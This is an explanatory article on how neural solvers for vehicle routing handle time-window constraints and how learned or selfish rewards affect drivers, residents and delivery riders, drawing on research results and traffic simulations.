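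Suppose one route is 10 km and punctual, and another is 8 km and 30 minutes late. At λ = 0.05 per minute, the late route has a penalized length of 8 + 1.5 = 9.5, so the policy selects it. With κ = 0 and a step size of 0.001, the next update adds 0.03 to λ. At λ = 0.08, the late route's penalized length is 10.4, so the policy switches to the punctual one. The update raises λ above the required threshold of about 0.067 without anyone having to calculate that threshold in advance.

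### Why Bi and colleagues keep the multiplier fixed

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the multiplier as a learned price, which rises when the cost exceeds the limit and can fall once the policy is safely within it. In practice the multiplier tends to overshoot, because it keeps rising until the cost is back at the limit. The policy then becomes overcautious, the multiplier falls, and the violations return. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) reduces these swings by making the multiplier respond to the current violation and its rate of change, as well as to the accumulated total. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) replaces this with a more general controller and shows that the two older updates are special cases of it.

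With a lateness limit of zero, the multiplier λ can never fall, because average lateness can't drop below zero. A policy that chooses stops at random will occasionally be late, and λ rises a little each time. Bi and colleagues kept λ fixed at 1 for a more practical reason. They found it inefficient to adjust the multiplier and the policy together.

*Position* (2025), which argues for constraints over fixed penalties in deep learning, shows that sometimes no fixed multiplier leads to the best solution. If the example had a third route, 9.5 km long and 10 minutes late, and the company allowed delays of up to 10 minutes, the third route would be the best one permitted. But the punctual route scores higher than the third if λ is above 0.05, and the 8 km route scores higher than the third if λ is below 0.075. Every value of λ meets at least one of these conditions, so the third route never scores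 highest.

This objection is much weaker when the limit is zero, since a high enough λ always makes the punctual route best in the example. Very short delays are harder to prevent. If being one minute late saves 2 km, λ has to exceed 2 per minute. Bi and colleagues therefore add a further penalty of 1 for each late stop, however short the delay. Their maps are squares with sides of length 1, so this penalty lowers the reward as much as driving the full width of the map.

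The size of the penalty still affects what the policy learns. Bi and colleagues found that a larger λ gave fewer late tours but longer ones. Li and colleagues measured the same trade-off on a related problem with draft limits, in which a ship collects cargo at every port and each port limits the load the ship may carry when it arrives. With 50 ports and a penalty weight of 1, their solver broke a limit in 0.19 per cent of its routes, and the routes were 2.52 per cent longer than the best known. Doubling the weight cut violations to 0.02 per cent but raised the excess length to 2.78 per cent. Halving it made training unstable and raised violations to 7.10 per cent and the excess length to 3.97 per cent.

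### How often the tours were late

Bi and colleagues tested these ideas on POMO, a solver that learns by comparing many tours of the same problem. Each time window lasts between half and three quarters of the estimated tour length in their easy problems, and between a tenth and a fifth in their medium ones. For the hard problems, a program draws a random tour and places a window around each arrival time, so a tour that meets every window always exists, but it crosses the map repeatedly. The best known tours of 100 customers have an average length of 51.2 on the hard problems, compared with about 7.8 without time windows.

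The solver builds eight tours for each problem, so failure can be measured in two ways. The solution rate is the percentage of all tours that break a time window, and the instance rate is the percentage of problems for which all eight tours break one. Each row of the table covers 10,000 problems and gives the solution rate, then the instance rate.

| Customers and difficulty | Length only | Length and penalty | With look-ahead | With look-ahead and learned mask |
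|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50, easy | 100 / 100 | 1.75 / 0.00 | 0.32 / 0.00 | 0.28 / 0.00 |
| 50, medium | 100 / 100 | 14.92 / 3.77 | 4.53 / 0.90 | 3.83 / 0.65 |
| 50, hard | 100 / 100 | 39.26 / 35.25 | 5.54 / 2.67 | 6.76 / 3.07 |
| 100, easy | 100 / 100 | 2.11 / 0.00 | 0.15 / 0.00 | 0.06 / 0.00 |
| 100, medium | 100 / 100 | 18.77 / 0.12 | 3.88 / 0.19 | 3.34 / 0.03 |
| 100, hard | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 31.49 / 16.27 | 13.18 / 6.48 |

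Trained on length alone, POMO produced no punctual tours, even on the easy problems. A late tour received the same reward as a punctual one of the same length, so training did not teach the policy to meet the time windows. The penalty for lateness fixed most of this on easy problems but had no visible effect on the hardest ones. Building 80 tours per problem instead of eight didn't help there either, because all 80 were late.

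The two rates can differ widely. On medium problems with 100 customers, nearly a fifth of the tours were late, but almost every problem had at least one punctual tour among its eight. On hard problems with 50 customers, 39 per cent of the tours were late and 35 per cent of the problems had no punctual tour. If the eight attempts had failed independently, only about 0.06 per cent of the problems would have had no punctual tour. The policy was failing on the same problems each time, so more attempts of the same kind would have helped little.

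### Looking one stop ahead

The last two columns of the table add a partial mask. Before allowing a stop, the program calculates when the van could reach each remaining customer directly from there. If any of them would already have closed, the program removes the stop. In the example with three customers, going to v3 next would get the van to v2 at hour 5, after v2 has closed, so the program leaves only v2 as a choice.

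As long as a detour through another stop is never quicker than driving direct, the check removes only stops that would make the tour late, but it does not remove all such stops. Suppose a van would reach a stop at hour 3 with two customers left, both closing at hour 5.5. Each is two hours from the stop and two hours from the other. The check permits the stop because the van could reach either customer by hour 5, but it would not reach the second until hour 7.

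On the hard problems with 100 customers, looking two stops ahead lowered the solution rate from 13.18 to 11.62 per cent and the instance rate from 6.48 to 5.63 per cent. But it increased the time for all 10,000 problems from 48 seconds to 35 minutes.

Even the one-step check slows training, because the program must repeat it for every pair of remaining stops. Bi and colleagues therefore trained a second output of the network to predict which stops the check would remove, and ran the exact check only at intervals to correct the predictions. This made training on problems with 100 customers 5.8 times faster. The predictions also gave better results than the exact check on the largest hard problems, but slightly worse results on hard problems with 50 customers.

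### The same problems with a conventional solver

LKH3, the conventional solver used for comparison in earlier tests, failed on only 0.07 per cent of the 10,000 hard problems with 100 customers. It took 1.4 days on 16 processor cores to work through them, while POMO with the learned mask took 48 seconds on one graphics card. OR-Tools, Google's open-source solver, failed on 89 per cent with a limit of 40 seconds per problem.

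A graphics card gets much of its speed from solving thousands of problems at once. A company routing a single van has only one problem to solve, which takes the neural solver about 0.9 seconds. The table compares the solvers on problems with 100 customers, giving the average length of the punctual tours and the share of problems for which each solver found no punctual tour.

| Solver | Time per problem | Easy | Medium | Hard |
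|---|---|---|---|---|
| LKH3 | 49 seconds to 3.2 minutes | 10.21, 0% | 18.74, 0% | 51.24, 0.07% |
| LKH3, stopped early | 0.9 seconds | 10.37, 0% | 19.00, 0% | 49.94, 97.28% |
| POMO with learned mask | 0.9 seconds | 10.66, 0% | 19.79, 0.03% | 51.39, 6.48% |

In equal time, LKH3 found shorter tours than the neural solver on the easy and medium problems and missed no time windows. The neural solver had a clear advantage only on the hard problems. The early-stopped LKH3 had the shortest average length on those, 49.94, but it failed on 97 per cent of them. Its average covers only the few problems it solved, whose tours happen to be short, so comparing the solvers on length alone would wrongly favour it.

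The two kinds of solver work well together. With a limit of 100 search trials per problem, LKH3 failed on 53 per cent of the hard problems. When it started from the neural solver's tours, it failed on 0.21 per cent with the same limit, taking about five seconds per problem. With 1,000 trials, the combination failed on 0.05 per cent, slightly fewer than LKH3 alone with 10,000 trials, and took about a quarter of the time.

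These problems may be easier than they seem. *Beware of the Classical Benchmark Instances for the Traveling Salesman Problem* (Soulignac, 2025) presents a simple exact solver that builds the tour backwards from the final return to the depot and minimises finishing time instead of distance. It solved every classical benchmark problem with 50 or more customers in under ten seconds, and any tour it accepts meets all the time windows. Soulignac warns that many neural solvers, including those of Bi and Li and their colleagues, train on problems generated in similar ways. But the same exact solver couldn't solve any of the problems with 30 or 40 customers on the roads of Lyon when the windows were loose. A low failure rate on tight artificial windows may therefore be weak evidence of how a solver would perform on a real delivery round.

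### Going back after a wrong choice

All the methods described so far build a tour in one pass and can't undo a choice. LMask, Li and colleagues' solver, can backtrack. It starts each step with a list of stops that the look-ahead check permits. If the list is empty, it returns to the previous stop, crosses off the choice that led to the dead end and picks another. In the example without look-ahead, the van would go to v3, find v2 unreachable, return to v1, cross off v3 and go to v2. The network also receives information about how often it has backtracked, so it can distinguish a first attempt from a correction.

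Li and colleagues prove that if a punctual tour exists and LMask may backtrack without limit, every tour it completes is punctual. LMask also never rules out a punctual tour, since it crosses off a stop only after every continuation from that stop has failed. The proof gives no useful bound on how long this takes. In practice LMask limits backtracking, and once it reaches the limit it permits any unvisited stop so that it can finish the tour, even if the tour is late. Training therefore still uses a penalty for lateness.

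With a budget of 300 backward steps, LMask found a tour that met every time window for all 10,000 hard problems with 100 customers. It took 18 seconds, and its tours were 0.21 per cent longer than those of PyVRP, a conventional solver that took 4.3 hours. In the same test, the solver with the learned mask failed on 6.60 per cent of the problems, close to the 6.48 per cent that Bi and colleagues had reported. LMask was equally reliable on medium problems, but its tours were 4.23 per cent longer than PyVRP's. The tight time windows of the hard problems leave little choice about the order of the stops, so a tour that meets them is almost certain to be close to the shortest.

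Backtracking needs a good policy to guide it. Li and colleagues also tried it with a random rule that favours customers who close early. With 64 attempts per problem, this combination solved 0.18 per cent of the hard problems with 50 customers and none of those with 100.

An early mistake can take many backward steps to undo. On one draft-limit problem with only 19 ports, the policy chose a wrong port at the ninth step, and many continuations from there looked possible. LMask had to try them before it could return to the mistake. It failed when allowed 10,000 backward steps and succeeded when allowed 11,000.

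Draft limits don't require any of this. Li and colleagues generate their test problems using a 2012 result that a draft-limit problem has a solution exactly when the ports can be visited in order of their limits, lowest first. The same test applies to whatever ports remain after part of the voyage. A program could therefore compute an exact mask by sorting the remaining ports, and the policy would never reach a dead end. Before training a network to cope with a constraint, it is worth checking whether the exact mask is hard to compute, as it is for time windows.

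### Repairing a finished route

*Towards Efficient Constraint Handling in Neural Solvers for Routing Problems* introduces Construct-and-Refine, a method that lets the solver finish a bad tour and then repairs it. One part of the network builds several tours. A second part improves the most promising ones, for instance by reversing part of a tour, as NICO does. In the example, the tour v0, v1, v3, v2 arrives late at v2. Reversing the pair v3, v2 gives v0, v1, v2, v3, which is on time.

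Older repair methods used up to 5,000 steps. Construct-and-Refine uses between five and 20, which works because its builder and repairer train together. The builder gets a bonus for producing varied tours, so the repairer has different tours to work on. When a repair succeeds, the builder learns to imitate the result. On hard problems with 50 customers, attaching a newly trained repairer to a finished builder lowered the failure rate only from 2.67 to 2.59 per cent, whereas training both together lowered it to zero with 20 repair steps.

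With ten steps, the method failed on 0.01 per cent of those problems, and its tours were 0.006 per cent longer than LKH3's. The method took 29 seconds for 10,000 problems. A solver that relied on repair alone needed 5,000 steps and 11.6 minutes to reduce its failure rate to 0.02 per cent.

With 100 customers, ten repair steps left 0.03 per cent of the problems unsolved, but the windows in this test were wider than in Bi and colleagues' original hard set. On the original set, the method failed on 3.52 per cent with 20 repair steps, after training on the wider windows. The look-ahead solver, trained on the tight windows and given the same time, failed on 4.62 per cent. The method did well for a policy that had never trained on such tight windows, but LMask had no failures on its own hard problems.

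### When a correct mask makes learning worse

The same research tested a mask that can be computed exactly but seems to do harm. In the test problem, a fleet of vans with limited capacity must collect and deliver goods within time windows, and each route has a maximum length. Checking only the next stop is enough to compute the mask exactly, because another van can serve any customer the first one misses. But with all these constraints, the mask removes more than 60 per cent of the stops from the policy's choices.

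With 100 customers, POMO trained with this mask produced routes 7.0 per cent longer than those of OR-Tools, which had 400 seconds per problem. The same network trained with a penalty instead produced routes 1.6 per cent shorter than those of OR-Tools. The masked policy had settled early in training on a worse way of building routes. *Towards Efficient Constraint Handling in Neural Solvers for Routing Problems* attributes this to strict masks leaving the policy too little to explore. On problems with only a capacity limit, the mask helped slightly. Removing it raised the gap from 0.86 to 0.92 per cent with 50 customers.

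A policy trained without the mask sometimes breaks the rules, so Construct-and-Refine switches the mask back on for a final rebuild that makes the routes valid. Before the rebuild, the policy had found no valid route for 1.9 per cent of the problems with 100 customers, and its routes for the others were 2.9 per cent shorter than those of OR-Tools. Afterwards, every problem had a valid route, and the routes were 2.4 per cent shorter. That loss of half a percentage point is small for a guarantee of valid routes, and the policy still benefits from learning without the mask.

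### What each method guarantees

The guarantees differ more than the failure rates suggest. The table assumes a single vehicle with time windows, except in the first row.

| Method | Guarantee | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Mask on capacity, unlimited trips | Every route is feasible | Almost none, though strict masks can hinder learning when there are many rules |
| Penalty with a fixed multiplier | None | Choosing the multiplier; longer routes if it is high |
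| One-step look-ahead | Removes only stops that lead to a late tour, but may miss some | A check on every pair of remaining stops |
| LMask | A punctual tour, if one exists and the budget is unlimited | Time, which can grow enormously after an early mistake |
| Construct-and-Refine | None | Training two parts together, then a few repair steps per tour |

None of these neural methods can prove that no tour meets every customer's time window. When LMask runs out of budget, the windows may be impossible to meet, or the policy may have made an early mistake. To find out which, a dispatcher has to use an exact solver.

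Checking a finished tour is much easier than finding one. In one pass along the route, a program can add up the driving and waiting times and compare each arrival with its time window. A company can therefore use a solver that doesn't guarantee valid tours, check every tour before a van leaves, and give the failures to a slower solver such as LKH3. At a failure rate of 6.48 per cent, LKH3 would have to handle about one hard problem in 15.

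### Rules that nobody wrote down

That check works because the closing times are in the data. Masks, penalties, backtracking and repair all need a formula that measures a violation or at least detects it. If the program has no information about the school on route B, the measured violation is zero, and multiplying it by a larger λ still gives zero.

Adding a written rule can even make the policy more likely to break an unwritten one. Suppose the van averages 30 km/h, so that route A takes 20 minutes, C takes 18 and B takes 16. Without a deadline, the company could have kept its van on A. If the customer's window closes 17 minutes after the van leaves, an exact mask removes A and C, leaving only B, which passes the school. With a penalty of 1 per minute of lateness, distance plus penalty comes to 13 for A, 10 for C and 8 for B, so the policy again chooses B. LMask would backtrack until it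 found B, and a repair program would change A or C into B. The final check would then pass the route, because the van arrives a minute before the window closes.

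## What drivers know and what other people pay, 2008 to 2026

A planner with no data about the school can't avoid it, but the company's drivers may avoid it anyway. If they often take a longer road than they need to, their trips contain information that the length reward leaves out. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to recover that information by looking for a reward that would explain people's behaviour.

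The result depends on whose behaviour it is. A driver's choices show how much of a burden a road is to the driver, which can be very different from how much of a burden the traffic is to the people who live there.

### Working out a price from choices

The basic difficulty is that too many rewards fit. A reward of zero for every road makes every route optimal, so it is consistent with anything a driver does. Real drivers also vary from day to day, so often no useful reward makes all their routes the best ones. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with both problems by predicting probabilities instead of a single best route. Each route has a cost, which is a weighted sum of features such as miles of motorway and number of left turns, and

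$$P(\text{route}) = \frac{e^{-\text{cost}(\text{route})}}{Z},$$

where $Z$ is the sum of $e^{-\text{cost}}$ over all the possible routes. If one route costs 1 less than another, drivers are $e$ times as likely to take it, or about 2.7 to 1. A difference of 2 gives odds of about 7.4 to 1. "Maximum entropy" means that, of all the distributions that match the drivers' average features, the method picks the one that assumes the least about anything else.

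In the earlier example, route A is 10 km long, route C is 9 km, and route B, which passes the school, is 8 km. Suppose that in 100 trips drivers take A 20 times, C 60 times and B 20 times, and that the model's only inputs are each route's length and whether it passes the school. Drivers prefer C to A by 3 to 1, so the penalty per kilometre is ln 3, or about 1.10. B is a kilometre shorter than C, so without the school they would prefer B to C by 3 to 1. They instead prefer C to B by 3 to 1, so the penalty for passing the school must be about 2.20, the same as for 2 km. In kilometres, the learned penalties are 10 for A, 9 for C and 10 for B. The planner picks C, so it avoids the school without an explicit rule.

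With thousands of roads, a program finds the weights by repeated correction. If it starts with a penalty of 1 per kilometre and none for passing the school, it predicts that 67 trips in 100 will pass the school. The drivers made 20 such trips, so the program raises the penalty for passing the school. It stops when the predicted averages match the observed ones.

Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, whose GPS devices recorded over 100,000 miles in 12 weeks. After discarding short, circular and noisy trips, they trained on a fifth of the rest and tested on 7,403 trips. On average, the predicted route shared 78.8 per cent of its distance with the driver's actual route, compared with 72.4 per cent for the fastest route, judged by road speeds. The predicted route matched at least 90 per cent of the distance on 53 per cent of trips, compared with 43 per cent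 for the fastest route.

The model still missed much of the route on nearly half the trips. Its 22 features covered only road type, speed, number of lanes and turns, so it couldn't learn that a driver was avoiding a school or a traffic jam.

### Google's 360 million adjustments

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) applied the idea to a worldwide road network with 200 million states, using 110 million training trips. Calculating probabilities for all possible routes is slow at that scale, so the researchers assumed that a driver considers many alternatives for the next few road segments and then follows the best route to the destination. Looking ten segments ahead gave the most accurate predictions and made training 70 per cent faster than the 2008 method.

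They compared the learned costs with the fastest route, and with the fastest route plus penalties that engineers had set by hand for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. The table gives results for car trips in nine cities. A match means the suggested route was identical to the driver's.

| Costs the planner uses | Trips matched |
|---|---|
| Predicted travel time | 40.3% |
| Travel time plus hand-set penalties | 42.7% |
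| Learned by a neural network from road features | 46.3% |
| Learned with a separate adjustment for every road segment | 49.3% |
| Both kinds of learning | 50.3% |

Worldwide, exact matches for cars rose from 42.8 per cent with hand-set penalties to 49.6 per cent, a relative gain of about 16 per cent. The relative gain was about 24 per cent for mopeds and scooters, which the researchers tested only in the nine cities. The average overlap between suggested and actual car routes rose less, from 69 to 72 per cent.

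The separate adjustments, about 360 million of them, contributed more than the neural network. Some of them correct map errors rather than reflect drivers' preferences. In Nottingham, the map marked a road as private because it had a gate, although the gate is never closed, so the planner suggested a long, narrow detour. Drivers used the road anyway, and from their trips the model learned a large positive adjustment that cancelled the error without anyone inspecting the gate.

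The trips came from people using the app for navigation. Some of them presumably took a road because Google had suggested it, so a match may partly measure agreement with the app's earlier advice. A fairer test would use trips by people driving without directions.

Google used inverse reinforcement learning only to set the weights of the road segments. When someone asks for directions, an ordinary graph search finds the route with the lowest total weight, as it would if the weights were plain distances. Using one stored weight per segment takes much less computation than running a learned policy at every junction for every request.

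### Amazon asks for the driver's order

Amazon's delivery drivers also often depart from the order of stops computed by the company's software, according to *Learning from Drivers to Tackle the Amazon Last Mile Routing Research Challenge* (2022). An experienced driver may know where to park, which roads are difficult at a given hour and which stops are easy to serve together. In 2021 Amazon and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology released records of real delivery routes and invited researchers to predict the order in which drivers would visit their stops. The contest attracted 229 teams, of which 48 qualified for the final.

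The scoring formula, which *A Bi-Objective Approach to Last-Mile Delivery Routing Considering Driver Preferences* (2024) sets out, is

$$\text{score} = SD \times \frac{ERP_{\text{norm}}}{ERP_e},$$

and lower is better. $SD$, the sequence deviation, measures how scrambled the predicted order is. If the driver visits stops 1, 2, 3 and 4 and the entry predicts 1, 3, 2, 4, it is 1/3. $ERP_e$ is the number of edits needed to turn one order into the other, and $ERP_{\text{norm}}$ weights those edits by travel time. Their ratio is therefore the average size of a mistake, which is small if the entry confused two neighbouring houses. An exact copy of the driver's order scores 0. The formula gives no credit for a short tour, so an entry that found a tour 2 km shorter than the driver's would score worse than one that copied the driver.

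The winning entry was *Constrained Local Search for Last-Mile Routing* (2021). The team looked for rules that good drivers' routes followed, mostly about the order of the small zones into which Amazon divides a delivery area. They gave these rules as constraints to LKH-AMZ, a conventional solver of the LKH family, and used no reinforcement learning. The organisers scored the entries on 3,072 routes that the teams had never seen.

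It isn't clear how much of this came from what the drivers knew. *Amazon Last-Mile Delivery Trajectory Prediction Using Hierarchical TSP with Customized Cost Matrix* (2023) describes another entry, which scored 0.038 on average in its own tests. With the zones in the right order, the score would have been 0.021 even if the stops within each zone were shuffled. The zones came from Amazon's planning, and the paper suggests that drivers mostly followed the plan, so the main challenge was working out how Amazon plans routes. The winning team thought the overall pattern probably came from Amazon's algorithms and the local changes from the drivers. Amazon didn't release the planned sequences, so nobody outside the company could separate the two.

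### Habit, ignorance and pressure

The Amazon data illustrate a general objection to learning rewards from behaviour. People may choose a route because they know it, because they haven't heard of a better one, or because someone is pressuring them. Ziebart and colleagues' model allows for scattered mistakes, but it can't distinguish a mistake that most drivers make from a preference. For example, people tend to think familiar routes are quicker than they are, so a model trained on their trips will learn to favour those routes.

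Deadline pressure can distort the model's estimate of the penalty drivers attach to passing the school. Suppose the company tightens its deadlines, and the same drivers now take A 10 times in 100, C 30 times and B 60 times. They still choose C over A by 3 to 1, so the penalty per kilometre hasn't changed. But they now choose B over C by 2 to 1, so the model lowers the penalty for passing the school from 2 km to 0.37 km, even though the drivers may dislike the road as much as before.

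Predicting a driver's choice can still be useful whatever the reason for it, for example when the aim is to suggest a route the driver will actually follow. Designers can also give the model the missing circumstances, such as how many minutes remained before each deadline, so that it can compare hurried trips with relaxed ones. Another option is to train the model only on the better routes. Planning experts had graded Amazon's routes as high, medium or low in quality, and *Probability estimation and structured output prediction for learning preferences* (2022) found that the lower-quality routes broke the zone order more often. Selecting routes by grade makes the experts' judgement part of the reward, which helps only if the experts notice what the drivers missed.

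These replies can improve the estimate of what drivers want. They don't help much with harm to other people, because drivers may leave it out of their choices even when they are well informed and have plenty of time. In the earlier example, the company counted the harm on route B as 5 km, while the estimate from the drivers' original choices was 2 km. If the side street on route C closed, the learned reward would rate A and B equally, although A would still be better by 3 km by the company's count.

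### Other people's short cuts

Navigation apps have produced this conflict on real streets. In Leonia, a small New Jersey town near the George Washington Bridge, apps filled residential streets with commuters avoiding queues on the main roads. In January 2018 the town closed about 60 streets to non-residents during rush hours. A state court struck down the rule that August, and the town passed a revised one.

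Even without reinforcement learning, a program that searches for the fastest path will send drivers down a quiet street whenever that saves a minute, because its score doesn't include the delay and noise for residents. Learning from drivers' trips wouldn't necessarily fix this, since many of the commuters were glad to save the minute.

### A free road that costs everyone 15 minutes

Drivers can also lose when each finds the quickest route. The German mathematician Dietrich Braess described the standard example in 1968. Suppose 4,000 drivers travel from a start to an end, either through A or through B. The road from the start to A takes $T/100$ minutes when $T$ drivers use it, and the road from A to the end always takes 45. The road from the start to B always takes 45 minutes, and the road from B to the end takes $T/100$. The drivers split evenly, and everyone's trip takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes.

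The city then opens a link from A to B that takes no time to cross. The first driver to go from the start to A, across the link to B and on to the end needs only about 40 minutes. Others follow, and both of the crowded roads slow down. When all 4,000 drivers use the link, each trip takes 40 + 40 = 80 minutes. No driver can save time by switching alone, because either of the old routes now takes 85 minutes. Each driver has maximised a reward of minus travel time, given what the others do, yet that reward has fallen from −65 to −80 for everyone.

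The missing quantity is the delay each driver causes the others. A driver who skips the link at A and takes the old road to the end loses 5 minutes. But the road from B to the end then has one fewer car, which saves the other 3,999 drivers 0.01 minutes each, or about 40 minutes altogether, so total travel time falls by about 35 minutes.

Closing the link would restore the 65-minute trips. The lowest possible average is slightly shorter, at 64.7 minutes, and requires 500 drivers to use the link while the rest split evenly between the old routes. Those 500 would take 45 minutes and the others 67.5, so someone would have to decide which drivers use the link.

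Michailidis, Ghebreab and Santos (2026), in *Inequality in Congestion Games with Learning Agents*, gave a version of this problem to 200 Q-learning agents whose reward was minus their travel time. Half of the agents started from one place and half from another. In theory, adding the free link raises their total travel time from 300 to 400 if everyone acts selfishly, although a total of 300 remains possible. The learning agents' total settled between the two. When agents from one starting place learned faster, they had shorter trips than the others, but the total stayed about the same, so an operator that looked only at the total would have missed the difference.

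### Fleets that learn their routes

Automated cars could avoid some of these losses if their reward included other people's time. Rafał Kucharski's group at Jagiellonian University in Kraków, which built the simulation framework *RouteRL* (2025), has run several recent experiments. In these experiments, simulated human drivers commute for hundreds of days until their choices settle. Automated vehicles that learn routes by reinforcement learning then replace some of the drivers.

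Akman, Psarou and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Collective Behaviors of Autonomous Vehicles on Urban Traffic Dynamics*, tried six rewards on the road network of Csömör, a small Hungarian town. They replaced 377 of 1,200 drivers with automated cars and, after a training period, let the remaining human drivers adapt too. The table shows the change in average travel times, where a plus sign means longer trips.

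| Reward | What each automated car tries to do | Automated cars | Human drivers | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Shorten its own trip | −4.6% | +0.7% | −1.0% |
| Collaborative | Shorten its own trip and other automated cars' trips | −4.3% | +0.7% | −0.9% |
| Competitive | Shorten its own trip and lengthen humans' trips | −4.6% | +0.8% | −0.9% |
| Social | Shorten its own trip and everyone's average | −4.2% | +0.7% | −0.9% |
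| Altruistic | Shorten everyone's average | +23.1% | −0.3% | +7.1% |
| Malicious | Lengthen humans' trips | +36.3% | +5.4% | +15.1% |

The social reward did almost nothing for human drivers. One likely reason is that it gives equal weight to the car's own time and to the average time of the cars travelling within about five minutes of it. If there are 300 such cars, delaying each by one second raises the average by one second, so the car would delay others by a total of 300 seconds to save itself slightly more than one.

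The altruistic result probably reflects a failure of learning. The selfish cars reduced everyone's average travel time by 1 per cent, so copying them would have earned the altruistic cars a higher reward than the policy they learned. A single car affects the average so little that its reward is nearly the same whether it chooses well or badly.

Psarou, Rams and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers*, used a more precise signal. After each simulated day, they ran the day again without one of the automated cars and added up how much time the other vehicles saved. This is the car's marginal cost, $m$, and its reward is

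$$r = -(\text{own travel time}) - \beta m,$$

where β sets how much other people's time counts. In Braess's traffic jam, leaving the link costs the driver 5 minutes and saves the others 40, so a driver with this reward would leave it if β were above 0.125.

They tested the reward on the road network of Ingolstadt in Germany, with 1,035 vehicles, 40 per cent of them automated. With selfish rewards (β = 0), human drivers' trips became 1.7 per cent longer than before the automated cars arrived, while the automated cars' trips became 3.7 per cent shorter. With β = 0.1, the increase for humans was 1.1 per cent, and the average saving for all vehicles rose from 0.5 to 0.9 per cent. The automated cars also did better, but by only 0.05 percentage points, much less than the variation between runs. The human drivers couldn't change their habits after the automated cars appeared, so the experiment doesn't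 show how a real city would respond.

Raising β to 0.2 helped humans a little more, but cut the automated cars' gain by 1.3 points and the overall gain by 0.5 points. At β = 0.5, the overall result was worse still. In principle, a higher β should help the city, because at β = 1 a car's reward falls by exactly as much as its route adds to total travel time. Its best route is then also the city's best, given what the others do. The decline suggests that the cars had trouble learning from $m$, which depends on small changes in the trips of hundreds of other vehicles.

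The method also takes a lot of computation, because training 414 automated cars for 10,000 days requires more than 4 million extra simulations. Psarou and colleagues reduced the computation by applying the marginal cost only to the cars whose choices affected traffic most. When they applied it to a tenth of the automated cars, those cars' trips became 0.2 per cent longer than before, while the selfish ones saved 4.2 per cent, which would give passengers a good reason to choose a selfish car.

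The same problem appears in Braess's example. If half of the 4,000 drivers refuse to use the link for everyone's sake, the others finish in 60 minutes and those who refuse take 75. Both times are shorter than the 80 minutes everyone would take if they all used the link, but the drivers who refuse gain less. Altruism does not always help overall, and Yi and Wei (2026), in *Routing Equilibrium in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Networks with Altruistic Autonomous Agents*, analyse when replacing selfish drivers with altruistic vehicles improves traffic and when it makes traffic worse.

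### When the fleet is large, or still learning

Who gains from a selfish fleet depends on its size. In *Social implications of coexistence of CAVs and human drivers*, Jamróz, Akman and colleagues (2025) simulated 1,000 drivers choosing between two routes across a river. Each day a central operator calculated the best way to divide its fleet between the routes, without using reinforcement learning. A small selfish fleet saved time at the human drivers' expense, but a large one shortened trips for both groups, because cars in a large fleet mostly delay each other and the operator has a reason to spread them out. However, the gains were less equal, with some trips much longer than others.

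Good routes are harder to learn when separate cars learn at the same time. *Autonomous Vehicles Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Routing Decisions* (Psarou, Akman and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation with only two routes and 22 vehicles, in which the best solution was for everyone to take the shorter route. One automated car learned this quickly. When ten learned together, most of the algorithms hadn't found the solution after 8,000 simulated days. Each car had to learn from traffic that the other nine kept changing.

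Results on real road networks are similar. In *URB*, Akman, Psarou and colleagues (2025) tested four learning algorithms in three towns, with 40 per cent of the vehicles automated. Only one algorithm gave the automated cars shorter trips than the humans they had replaced, and only in the smallest town, in two runs out of three. A simple rule that always takes the route that would be fastest on empty roads beat all four algorithms in every town. In the smallest town, trips for the remaining human drivers rose from 3.15 minutes to at least 3.24. If such cars trained on real streets, their experiments would delay other road users.

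### Couriers and the clock

In food delivery, much of the burden falls on the riders. In September 2020 the Chinese magazine Renwu reported that the maximum time the country's delivery platforms allowed for a 3 km delivery had fallen from an hour in 2016 to 38 minutes in 2018. Riders said that the app sometimes directed them the wrong way along a street and calculated the delivery time from that shorter, illegal route. Riders who were late lost money, so many sped or ran red lights.

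The sociologist Sun Ping, who had studied the riders for years, told the magazine that their speeding also gave the system new data, which was used to justify shorter deadlines. A model that learned rewards from these trips would have the same problem as the one that lowered the penalty for the school, because it would treat what riders did under pressure as what they were willing to do.

The investigation doesn't establish whether any platform used reinforcement learning to set these times. A program that predicts delivery times from past trips, together with a fine for missing them, is enough to produce the effect.

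The platforms responded within days. Ele.me said it would let customers offer a rider an extra 5 or 10 minutes, and Meituan promised 8 minutes of flexibility. In July 2021 seven Chinese government bodies told food platforms not to use the "strictest algorithm" to assess riders, and to relax delivery times where appropriate. A longer deadline lets a rider obey the traffic lights and still be on time, without relying on the customer's goodwill for extra minutes. National rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, also require platforms that assign work by algorithm to protect workers' pay and rest.
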